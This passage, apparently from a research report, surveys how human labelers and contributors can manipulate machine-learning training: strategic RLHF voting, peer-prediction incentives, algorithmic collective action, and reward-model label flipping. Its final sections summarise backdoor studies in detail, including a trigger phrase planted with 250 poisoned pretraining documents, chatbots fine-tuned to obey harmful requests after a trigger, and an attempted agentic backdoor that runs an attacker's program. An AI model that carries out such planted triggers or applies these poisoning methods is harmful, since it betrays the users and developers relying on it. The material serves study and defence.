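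Spoiling training data is a different problem because the saboteur alters the examples from which a rule is learned. The applicant alters their own data to get past a rule that Jury has already learned from correctly labeled examples. The vendor can correct for this gaming because every applicant wants to pass, so it knows which way the scores will shift. It can't predict the effect of a labeler's false votes, which could push a model in any direction.

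### Labelers who want the model to share their views

Some labelers may care how the finished model behaves and vote strategically to move it toward their own opinions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case. In the paper's model, each answer has measurable features, and each labeler gives every feature a weight. An answer's value to a labeler is the weighted sum of its features. The developer estimates each labeler's weights from their votes and looks for the behavior with the highest average value across all labelers.

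One of their examples has two labelers and two possible styles of answer. Call the labelers Ana, who cares only about detail, and Ben, who cares only about plain language. Ana can get the more detailed style by pretending to dislike plain language as much as Ben likes it:

| Style | Detail | Plain language | Total value if both are honest | Total value if Ana lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
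| Technical | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the developer picks the balanced style, which is worth 0.5 to each. If Ana lies, her answers cancel out Ben's preference and the developer picks the technical style, which is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. A labeler can therefore gain by lying under a published method that maximizes labelers' average satisfaction, and a similar example shows the same for one that tries to help whichever labeler is worst off.

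The harm can be much larger. In a hypothetical group of eleven labelers, ten each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and the eleventh cares only about humor. One possible model is almost perfectly accurate and has no humor. The other has no accuracy, a tiny amount of humor (0.01), and elaborate formatting that nobody wants. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about formatting, with a weight of 1, the second model narrowly wins. The total value to all eleven people falls from about 1 to 0.01, while the liar gains only 0.01.

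Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude from a general version of this case that a single strategic labeler can make the result "almost arbitrarily bad", although the loss can't exceed what the best model was worth. But the example works only if the honest labelers have very weak preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the ten honest labelers, with a weight of 0.1, picks a fully accurate answer over a completely inaccurate one only 52% of the time, while the liar, with a weight of 1, picks the formatted answer 73% of the time. Labelers who cared about accuracy as much as most people presumably do would easily outvote the liar.

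### What it costs to remove the reason to lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no procedure can be fully strategyproof, meaning that nobody can manipulate it, and also guarantee a good model. With k labelers, any such procedure can, in the worst case, produce a model worth only 1/k as much as the best one.

Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and nobody can manipulate it, one voter must decide every outcome. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a rule that lets one labeler decide will pick that person's favorite, worth only about 1 in total, even if the labeler is chosen by lottery.

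Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by assuming that a developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior separately. Their method uses each labeler's own votes to estimate how much weight that labeler gives each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model with the best worst-case result across the weights that fit the data.

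The median protects against exaggeration better than the average does. Suppose four labelers weight detail at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fifth, who dislikes it, weights it at −0.2. The average is 0.16, so a developer using averages would make answers more detailed. If the fifth labeler claims a weight of −2, the average falls to −0.2 and the developer makes them less detailed. The median is 0.2 in both cases. The fifth labeler can change it only by claiming a weight above 0.2, which would push the model toward more detail.

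Ana and Ben's example violates the assumption that features can be adjusted separately, because the technical style adds detail but makes the language less plain. Many real features conflict in this way, since an answer can't, for example, become both longer and shorter.

The guarantees also require a lot of data. If each of k labelers compares n pairs of answers and there are d features, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Four times as many comparisons therefore halve it. Leaving out constants and some technical factors, the model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most about:

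√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The √(d/k) part comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The rest comes from errors in estimating the labelers' weights, and it grows with the number of labelers unless each makes more comparisons. A developer that doubles its labelers needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep this part the same, or eight times as many in total. Even if all the labelers want the same thing, the guarantee is k times weaker than for a single labeler who makes n comparisons. These are upper limits on the loss, so a real model might do much better. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs but don't report trying it on a language model.

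Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found other strategyproof procedures, which don't require separately adjustable features. One is to hold a vote on each question and count only which answer each labeler prefers. Nobody can exaggerate, because the votes don't record how strongly a labeler prefers an answer. Another is to answer each question as a randomly chosen labeler would. The developer doesn't have to choose a labeler at random every time, because one model can reproduce the average effect of doing so, or at least approximate it as closely as the developer likes.

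Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training on everyone's pooled votes has the same average effect as letting a random labeler answer each question, if the training questions resemble the ones users later ask. It is also strategyproof if labelers, when answering honestly, always vote for the answer they prefer. Real labelers are less consistent, which leaves some room for manipulation. Someone who mildly prefers answer A might honestly choose it 73% of the time, but could exaggerate that preference by choosing it every time.

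The lottery can also lose nearly all of the best model's value when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They didn't find it, and the losses were limited. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data still ended up worse off than if the model had picked answers at random, but this also happened under ordinary training.

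A strategyproof rule gives a saboteur no reason to stop. It ensures that people gain nothing by hiding what they want, but a saboteur wants a bad model, so a vote for the worst answer is honest. The contractor who told 404 Media about choosing the worst responses would have no reason to vote differently. The choice of rule does affect how much damage a saboteur can do. With 300 labelers, the lottery would use the saboteur's vote on about one question in 300, while under majority voting that vote could change the result only if the others were almost evenly split.

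### Charging people for their influence

Developers could also use money to encourage honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses strategyproof training alongside Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, in which each person pays for the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

In the example with Ana and Ben, Ana's lie leaves Ben 0.5 worse off, so she would have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. If she answers honestly, Ben is unaffected and she pays nothing. However, labelers expect to earn money, and this scheme charges them for influence. A vendor could deduct the charge from a bonus, but it would first have to put a dollar value on how much each labeler cares about detail or plain language. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical, so their method doesn't use them.

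### Paying for agreement

A developer can pay for accuracy when it knows the right answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, for example, studies a bonus for labelers who do well on hidden questions with known answers. Peer prediction, which is meant for cases where nobody knows the right answer, pays people according to how their answers compare with those of others who did the same task.

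Paying for simple agreement would be a mistake, because everyone could collect the full amount by clicking "safe" every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

score = agreement on the same task − agreement expected by chance

Agreement on a task is 1 if the two labelers give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The scheme estimates chance agreement from the answers they gave on different tasks. Two people who always click "safe" agree just as often on different tasks as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

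Suppose half of all answers are safe and half are unsafe, and each labeler judges correctly 80% of the time. Two honest labelers are both right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree 68% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

| What labelers do | Agreement on the same task | Expected by chance | Average score |
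|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Everyone always gives the same answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One labeler reverses every answer | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 for that labeler |
| Everyone reverses every answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

A lone saboteur scores 0.36 less per task than an honest labeler. Someone who reverses only one answer in ten still scores 0.144, or 80% of the honest score, so occasional sabotage carries only a small penalty. An honest labeler also scores −0.18 when the scheme compares them with someone who reverses everything. This rarely happens in a large pool, but in a small one a saboteur could noticeably reduce an honest colleague's pay.

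If everyone reverses their answers, the labels are worse than having none, yet everyone earns as much as they would for honest work. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge this, but call the strategy "rather unnatural" and risky. They also assume that labelers don't know whom the scheme compares them with, which makes collusion harder. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), which extends the approach to more than two labels, dismisses such relabeling because it requires coordination and pays no better than telling the truth. That argument is reasonable for people who only want money, but people who want to spoil the data can do so this way without losing any pay.

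The buyer can make collective lying more expensive by adding some trusted labelers. If one comparison in ten is with an honest labeler, those who reverse every answer earn 0.144 per task instead of 0.18. But a person who cares about the outcome might be willing to give up that 0.036.

Peer prediction has another weakness that doesn't require malice. Suppose labelers compare two answers and all pick the longer one, which appears first half the time. They always agree on the same pair and would agree half the time by chance, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They do much less work than honest labelers and score almost three times as much.

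*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when people can base their answers on more than one thing, no universal peer-prediction scheme can guarantee that honesty is the most attractive arrangement for everyone in every setting. Buyers can add spot checks against known answers, but paying labelers based only on those checks can require fewer of them than combining them with peer prediction. This is because spot checks alone give each labeler a reason to be honest whatever the others do, while peer prediction has to draw labelers away from the best arrangement they could reach as a group.

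Some other versions assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. The scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh requires very little information about people's beliefs, but it assumes that labelers are right more often than not.

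### When a job is worth more than the fee

*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that research on peer prediction generally assumes people care only about the payment, not about what the buyer does with their answers. Someone who expects the model to take their job cares about both. Payments may still work, even though the job is usually worth far more than any labeling fee, because the incentive to sabotage depends on how much one person's sabotage changes the chance of losing the job.

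Suppose a labeler expects to lose $100,000 in future earnings if the model succeeds. The vendor pays a bonus of $1 per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, and the labeler does 1,000 tasks alongside honest colleagues. Reversing every answer would cost the labeler $0.36 per task, or $360 in total. Sabotage makes financial sense only if it lowers the chance of the $100,000 loss by more than 0.36 percentage points.

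One labeler in a pool of 300 has little effect on the votes, so a $360 penalty should deter them from reversing answers even though the job is worth nearly 280 times as much. Reversing only one answer in ten makes little difference to this result, since it cuts both the penalty and the likely effect to about a tenth.

By contrast, if one of ten rare specialists on a project could lower their chance of losing their job by 2 percentage points, sabotage would be worth $2,000 to them. The vendor would have to raise the bonus above $5.56 per point, which gives each honest specialist about $1,000 for the 1,000 tasks. The total for ten people is $10,000, which the vendor could easily afford on a contract like the $500,000 one in Lambert's example. But the vendor has to guess how much each specialist fears losing and how much influence they think they have. Someone who greatly overestimates their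 own influence may ignore a bonus that should be enough.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies outside interests more generally. In its main example, a city asks climate scientists how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers. A scientist whose property would lose value if the city built barriers has a reason to understate the risk. The city can later see whether a flood happened and pay the scientists for accurate predictions.

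Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget can guarantee completely honest reports if the scientists' answers affect the decision at all. When the city bases its spending on the scientists' average estimate, the distortion it can't rule out is roughly proportional to:

(total outside interests / total budget) × (1 / number of scientists)

Doubling the budget halves the distortion. Adding scientists also helps, because each has less influence over the average. If twice as many take part, with the same pay and outside interest per person, the ratio of interests to budget stays the same but the distortion halves. This fits the labeling example, in which a modest bonus was enough for a large pool but not for a small one.

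The result is different for bribes. A rival company that paid labelers to spoil data would have to offer each of them more than they lost in bonuses, and if the bonuses were large enough, the bribes would cost more than the sabotage was worth. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough bonus budget can rule out such bribes under suitable conditions. This doesn't apply to labelers who spoil data out of concern for their own jobs, because nobody has to pay them to do it.

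The city also has an advantage over an AI developer because it eventually finds out whether there was a flood, while a developer often never learns which of two answers was better. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer-prediction scheme that handled outside interests.

Payments do even less to influence people who want to damage a model for its own sake. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, describe hostile contributors as "unlikely to respond to monetary incentives" and instead design payments that keep everyone else honest while a small hostile group colludes. Without such protection, honest people might give wrong answers because they expected the saboteurs to make those answers pay better. The payments are guaranteed to work only with enough tasks or labelers, and one of the results behind this guarantee tolerates at most one corrupted batch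 of data in 900.

Paying for agreement also does little to stop withholding. If several financial advisers leave tax out of their rubrics, the rubrics still match and the advisers all collect the bonus. The scheme could even penalize an adviser who includes tax.

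## How few people can steer a model by coordinating their data?

About 1% of contributors may be enough to make a model respond in a chosen way to a rare signal. In an experiment with resumes, less than 0.5% was enough. Making a model worse at its ordinary work probably takes far more people.

The 1% figure follows from a theory that Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues developed and then tested in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). Hardt had earlier co-written *Strategic Classification*, in which a firm plans for people who game its rule. In the 2023 paper, the people do the planning and the firm trains on whatever data it receives.

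### How a group plants a signal

Suppose a freelancing platform trains a classifier to tag each resume with a skill. Some freelancers agree to put an unusual dash in their resumes and to list themselves as database administrators, whatever work they do. If the classifier learns to associate the dash with database administration, it will give that tag to anyone who adds the dash later. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

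The members of the group make up a share α of all contributors, so the firm trains on a mixture:

training data = α × altered data + (1 − α) × ordinary data

The group's success is the probability that the model gives an ordinary new resume the target tag once someone adds the dash to it. The critical mass is the smallest α at which the group reaches a chosen level of success.

A small group can succeed because the best classifier for the mixture gives each resume the tag that is most common among resumes like it. Members don't have to outnumber all the other freelancers. They only have to outnumber the few who already use the dash. The paper's guarantee is:

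success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

- (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary contributors for each member.
- ξ is the signal's rarity, meaning the share of ordinary data that already contains it.
- Δ is the largest gap, on ordinary data with the signal, between the probability of the strongest competing label and that of the target label. It is 1 if such data always carry some other label and 0 if the target is already the most likely one.
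- ε measures how far the firm's classifier falls short of the best one for its data.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 resumes belong to members, with ξ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and a perfect classifier. Among the other 99,000 resumes, 99 contain the dash, and all 99 carry a competing tag. If each closely resembled a different altered resume, they could cancel out 99 of the 1,000. The guaranteed success is therefore 1 − 99/1,000, or about 90%.

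Rearranging the formula gives a limit on the critical mass for any target level of success S:

critical mass ≤ Δξ / (1 − S − ε/(1 − ε) + Δξ)

For 90% success with Δ = 1, it gives these values:

| Ordinary data that already contain the signal (ξ) | Perfect classifier (ε = 0) | Imperfect classifier (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 68% |

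The figures for an imperfect classifier are less certain. Hardt and colleagues treat a classifier as within ε of the best if it would be the best for some data that differ from the real data by at most ε. A group that makes up 2% of the data changes the data by at most 2%, so a classifier that ignored the group completely would still count as within 0.05 of the best, and the group's signal would fail.

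*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by measuring the shortfall separately for each example. Its formula gives a critical mass of 1.2% instead of 2.1%. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) keeps a definition like the original but applies it more strictly. At ε = 0.05, its guarantee generally requires more than 5% of contributors. An imperfect classifier might therefore barely change the critical mass or multiply it by five, depending on where its errors occur.

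### The resume experiment

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues trained a small language model more than 2,000 times on resumes from a gig platform. They used 25,000 of the 29,783 resumes for training and the rest for testing. The model had to predict which of ten software and IT skills each resume showed. The researchers altered some resumes by inserting a small dash, found in no other resume, after every 20 words and changing the skill label to the target.

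Altering fewer than 100 resumes, or under 0.4% of the training data, was enough for near-perfect success. Varying the spacing between dashes from 10 to 50 words made little difference. Longer training made the signal easier to plant, which fits the theory's prediction that a better classifier is easier to steer.

Freelancers can edit their own resumes, but a platform may not let them choose the label. The researchers therefore also tested a text-only version, in which only people who already had the target skill added the dash. It took about 10% of the resumes with that skill:

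| Target skill | Share of resumes with the skill | Altered resumes needed | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 11% | about 275 | 1% |
| Web developer | 23% | about 575 | 2% |
| Software developer | 50% | about 1,250 | 5% |

A few hundred resumes were therefore enough for the two less common skills. Even then, the text-only version reliably got the target skill onto the model's list of predictions but not to the top.

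The theory suggests a reason. Without control over labels, the guarantee depends on p, the lowest probability that any resume carries the target label. For 90% success with ξ = 0.001 and a perfect classifier, the critical mass is at most 1% if p is 0.5, but 9% if p is 0.1 and 99% if p is 0.01. The dash is less likely to change the prediction when the other words in a resume point strongly to a different skill. To test this, the researchers weakened the competing evidence by randomizing some of the training labels, and the text-only version then made the target label the top prediction much more often.

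Paid labelers usually choose the label but not the text, the reverse of freelancers. They would have to agree on a signal that already appears in their tasks, such as an unusual phrase, and mark every answer containing it as better. People who write demonstrations or their own prompts control both the text and the label, so they could probably plant a signal more easily.

### Steering a model without making it worse

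The theorem measures success only on examples that contain the signal. The classifier in the resume example could mislabel everyone who uses the dash and still work perfectly for everyone else. This would suit freelancers who want to appear in more searches, but it would not help labelers who hope to keep a model from learning their job.

To make the classifier fail on ordinary resumes, a group would have to compete with nearly all the data. If the "signal" were something every resume contains, ξ would be 1, and the formula would require 91% of contributors for guaranteed 90% success. (Fewer might be enough, since this is a guarantee. But to overturn labels that everyone else agrees on, across all resumes, the group would need at least half the data.)

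Two other results in the paper also suggest that removing useful knowledge is harder than adding a meaningless association. One concerns groups that want a classifier to ignore a feature, such as video makers who don't want a platform to judge their work by its length. If knowing the length changes the probability of a label by at most 1 percentage point on average, the critical mass for 90% success is up to 17%, even with a perfect classifier. It rises further if length matters more.

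The other result concerns moving a whole model toward a version the group prefers. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the group has to cancel the push from ordinary data:

critical mass ≤ ordinary push / (ordinary push + members' push)

Both pushes are averages per example, measured at the version of the model the group wants. If members can push with a strength of 4 and ordinary data resist with a strength of 0.1, about 2.4% of contributors are enough. If ordinary data resist with a strength of 1, the group needs 20%. The worse the group's version fits ordinary data, the more resistance it meets. This result covers only simpler models whose training has a single best solution. For models like neural networks, the paper's guarantee requires the group to see the model after each training step and adjust its data, which labelers can rarely do.

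Music recommendations are a good example of steering that leaves the service largely intact. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist. For the simulation, they took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on a public collection of a million Spotify playlists.

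Where the fans put the song mattered a great deal. Putting it at the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective. It worked better to put it right after the rarest song in the playlist. Almost half of the songs in the collection appear only once, so a single playlist can be the recommender's only evidence of what should follow such a song. Another method was to put the new song just before a very popular one, so that many fans targeted similar contexts.

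When fans controlled only 60 playlists, the song they promoted got a share of recommendations up to 25 times its share of the training data. That was 40 times what an average song with the same number of appearances got. But 60 playlists are less than 0.01% of the data, so the recommender still suggested the song for fewer than one playlist in 400. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced a relevant song. A platform would have little reason to notice the change, and the fans would have put little pressure on it.

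The firm in the theory also does nothing to defend itself. A rare signal needs few people, but a company can easily find and delete a dash that hardly anyone else uses. A more common signal would be harder to spot but would need more people. In the table above, the critical mass rises from 1% to 9% if 1% of ordinary resumes already contain the signal. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial" because members are pursuing their own legitimate interests. A security team that found the planted signal would probably still call it a backdoor and try to remove it.

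### Mistakes by members and interference from other groups

The theorem assumes that everyone in the group follows the plan. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that when they don't, mistakes with labels do the most damage.

In the earlier example, suppose 300 of the 1,000 members forget the dash. That leaves 700 altered resumes against the 99 ordinary ones that contain it, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 86%. Now suppose those 300 remember the dash but leave their old label in place. In the worst case, their labels all name the same competing skill and cancel out another 300 altered resumes. Only 400 then count against the same 99 ordinary ones, and the guarantee falls to 75%. If half the members forget the dash, the guarantee is still 80%, but if half leave the wrong label, there is no guarantee. Organizers may therefore do better with a small group that follows instructions than with a large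 one that doesn't, and *Sync or Sink* advises them to weigh this trade-off.

Real groups also don't know ξ or Δ in advance. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who risk altering their data will want some assurance beforehand that the plan will work. Members can pool their unaltered data to estimate both, and the estimates improve as the group grows. By the inequality the paper uses, 100 members can estimate a proportion to within about 12 percentage points with 95% confidence, while 100,000 members can get within 0.4 points. A group made up of 1% of users would have 100 members on a platform with 10,000 users and 100,000 on one with 10 million. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. But someone would have to recruit 100,000 people without the platform finding out, which seems a bigger obstacle than a poor estimate.

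Several groups may act on one model at the same time, such as labelers who want better pay, labelers who want to spoil the model, and artists protecting their styles. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the resume experiment with two groups, each with its own target skill. Groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to about 25% when both acted at once. Groups can interfere with each other unintentionally because they are changing the same model. In a separate test on film ratings, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

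Battiloro and colleagues extended the theorem to cover this situation. For a perfect classifier, their guarantee is:

success ≥ 1 − Δξ × (ordinary contributors / members) − overlap × (rivals / members)

Rivals are members of other groups who want a different label. Overlap is the share of their altered examples that happen to contain the first group's signal. The table shows the guarantee for a group of 1,000 among 100,000 contributors, again with ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1:

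| Other group | Overlap | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| 1,000 people who want a different label | 5% | 85% |
| 5,000 people who want a different label | 5% | 66% |
| 1,000 people who want a different label | 100% | none |
| 1,000 people who want the same label | any | 90% |

Groups could avoid most of this interference by telling each other which signals they use, but every extra person who knows a signal could leak it to the company. A later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), derives guarantees that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the other groups' sizes and plans.

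### Who would join?

A small critical mass doesn't solve the free-rider problem. Hardt and colleagues add a simple model of the decision to join. Joining costs c, members get a benefit equal to the group's success, and everyone else gets a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile if:

success > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose the burden of joining equals a tenth of the benefit of complete success, and outsiders get half the benefit that members get. Joining is then worthwhile once success exceeds 20%. With the earlier values and a perfect classifier, about 125 people out of 100,000 are enough to guarantee that level of success. Above that number, everyone gains by joining, so the group can sustain itself. Someone still has to recruit the first 125, which a union could do by compensating them.

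If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, which no group can reach. Labelers who try to protect a whole occupation are in roughly this position. A planted signal can give members a more exclusive benefit, because only people who know about the dash can use it. The benefit lasts only as long as members keep the dash secret, and the 99,000 other freelancers would have a strong reason to copy it.

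### Training that limits each person's influence

A company might make coordination harder, without trying to detect it, by training with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from the model about any one person's data. At each training step, the company caps how far a single example can push the model's parameters and adds random noise to the combined update. The cap weakens each push and the noise can hide a small group's influence, but many people can still push in the same direction.

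Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, measured the effect of stronger privacy using the freelancer resumes, two collections of images and a bank's marketing records. In all four datasets, it raised the critical mass needed for near-perfect success but also made the company's model less accurate. They conclude that a company can't use privacy to block a sizable group without making its model uncompetitive.

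They found no specific evidence that any company had used privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action, but they warn that one could. Members might want some of this protection themselves, because the same noise makes it harder to tell from the model who took part. It wouldn't hide them from the company, which has the original data.

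## How much damage can a few hostile contributors do?

A few hostile people can barely lower a model's general quality, because most of the training data comes from others. They can do more damage by planting a single behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. In one set of experiments, 250 documents were enough to make models write gibberish after a particular phrase. In another, halving the signal that a reward model learned required corrupting between a sixth and a third of all preference labels.

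### One labeler among hundreds

Suppose 80% of honest labelers prefer answer A to answer B, and hostile labelers invert a share q of the labels by voting against their real judgment. The share of votes for A is then:

share for A = 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q

This gives 77% at q = 5% and 68% at q = 20%. The gap between the reward model's two scores, which is the natural logarithm of the votes for A divided by the votes for B, falls from 1.39 to 1.21 at q = 5% and to 0.75 at q = 20%, a loss of about 13% and 46%. The table gives the loss for closer and clearer pairs as well:

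| Honest labelers who prefer A | 1 label in 300 inverted | 5% inverted | 10% inverted | 20% inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7% | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 13% | 25% | 46% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 23% | 38% | 59% |

The contractor who told 404 Media about choosing the worst answers worked alongside hundreds of others. Even if that contractor had inverted every label, the loss on a typical pair would have been around 1%. Honest disagreement is far larger. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to judge pairs from a widely used preference dataset, and they agreed with its existing labels only 56% of the time.

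Answer A keeps the higher score until half the labels are inverted. A smaller gap can still weaken training. Developers usually reward the main model for high scores but penalize it for drifting too far from its starting point, so if the scores shrink and the penalty stays the same, the model changes less. A developer who notices can lower the penalty.

What matters is the saboteur's share of the labels on a given subject, which can be much higher than their share of the workforce. Suppose a project has 300 labelers but only two who read Icelandic. If one of them inverts everything, q is 50% for Icelandic, and the votes no longer show which Icelandic answers are better. If the saboteur is the only one, an 80–20 preference turns into 20–80 and the reward model learns to favor the worse answers. (Votes in other languages would probably make up for some of this.)

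Buying several labels per item helps only if they come from different people. In the Anthropic dataset that many of these experiments use, a single person wrote each prompt and judged the two answers to it, so no one else could outvote an error. On common subjects, thousands of similar pairs outweigh a bad label.

### What happens when researchers invert the labels

Wu also tested inverted labels directly, training two reward models with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random. In the model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of the labels were swapped. In the model with 2 billion, that took 33%. The formula above predicts this halving at 22% for an 80–20 pair, so it is roughly right. The larger model tolerated more swapped labels, but two models are too few to show that size was the reason.

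The damage barely showed up in the usual test of a reward model, which measures how accurately it picks the preferred answer. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points.

To see how this affects the answers users get, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each damaged reward model to pick the best, and then scored the picks with a reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of choosing among many answers shrank as the damage grew, and with half the labels swapped the picks were no better than random. But every damaged model gave its own picks higher scores the more answers it had to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

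Which labels Wu swapped also mattered. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is surprising because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single false label has the most effect on a clear-cut pair. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from close calls. If that holds for larger models, a saboteur could do the most harm on the pairs where a false label looks least suspicious. The evidence is still tentative, since it comes from one experiment with small models.

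### General damage during pretraining

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much worse a language model gets at predicting clean text when part of its pretraining data is corrupt. They trained poisoned and clean models that were otherwise alike and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, C is a constant, and damage is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The exponent a determines how much harm a small amount of poison does. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, but only to almost a third if a is 0.5.

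Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2, because small changes to a model trained on clean data raise its error very little. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and varied with model size and training length. They explain this by arguing that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. In a simplified model built on that idea, the exponent can fall below 1, in which case small amounts of poison do more harm than an exponent of 2 would predict.

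A small group would still have trouble supplying even a small share of a large model's training data. The largest model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens, so 1% would be 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length used in the study.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If it is a percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

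The researchers planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The models were supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behavior partly because they could measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. The backdoor is close to harmless because ordinary users would almost never type the phrase.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

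One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and the researchers considered an increase of 50 a clear success. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Hardt and colleagues' theory of planted signals may explain why the extra clean text didn't help. A group has to outweigh only the ordinary data that already contain its signal. If no ordinary document contains the trigger, adding billions more of these documents doesn't teach the model a different response to it.

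Souly and colleagues also tested a second behavior, switching from English to German. They took a model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its training and continued training it on different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished chatbots to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

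Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. It faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain the differences.

None of the study's models with poisoned pretraining data went through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training might remove a backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It adds that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting documents into a training set than by the number they could write.

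The study also didn't test attacks meant to lower a model's general performance, so it offers little evidence that a web author could make chatbots worse at ordinary tasks.

### Newer tests of poisoned pretraining

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a much more dangerous behavior, a backdoor that would make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

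The attack failed in all five runs that used 250 poisoned documents, with a 0% success rate at all three model sizes. Each setup was run only once, but together the results are good evidence that 250 documents aren't always enough.

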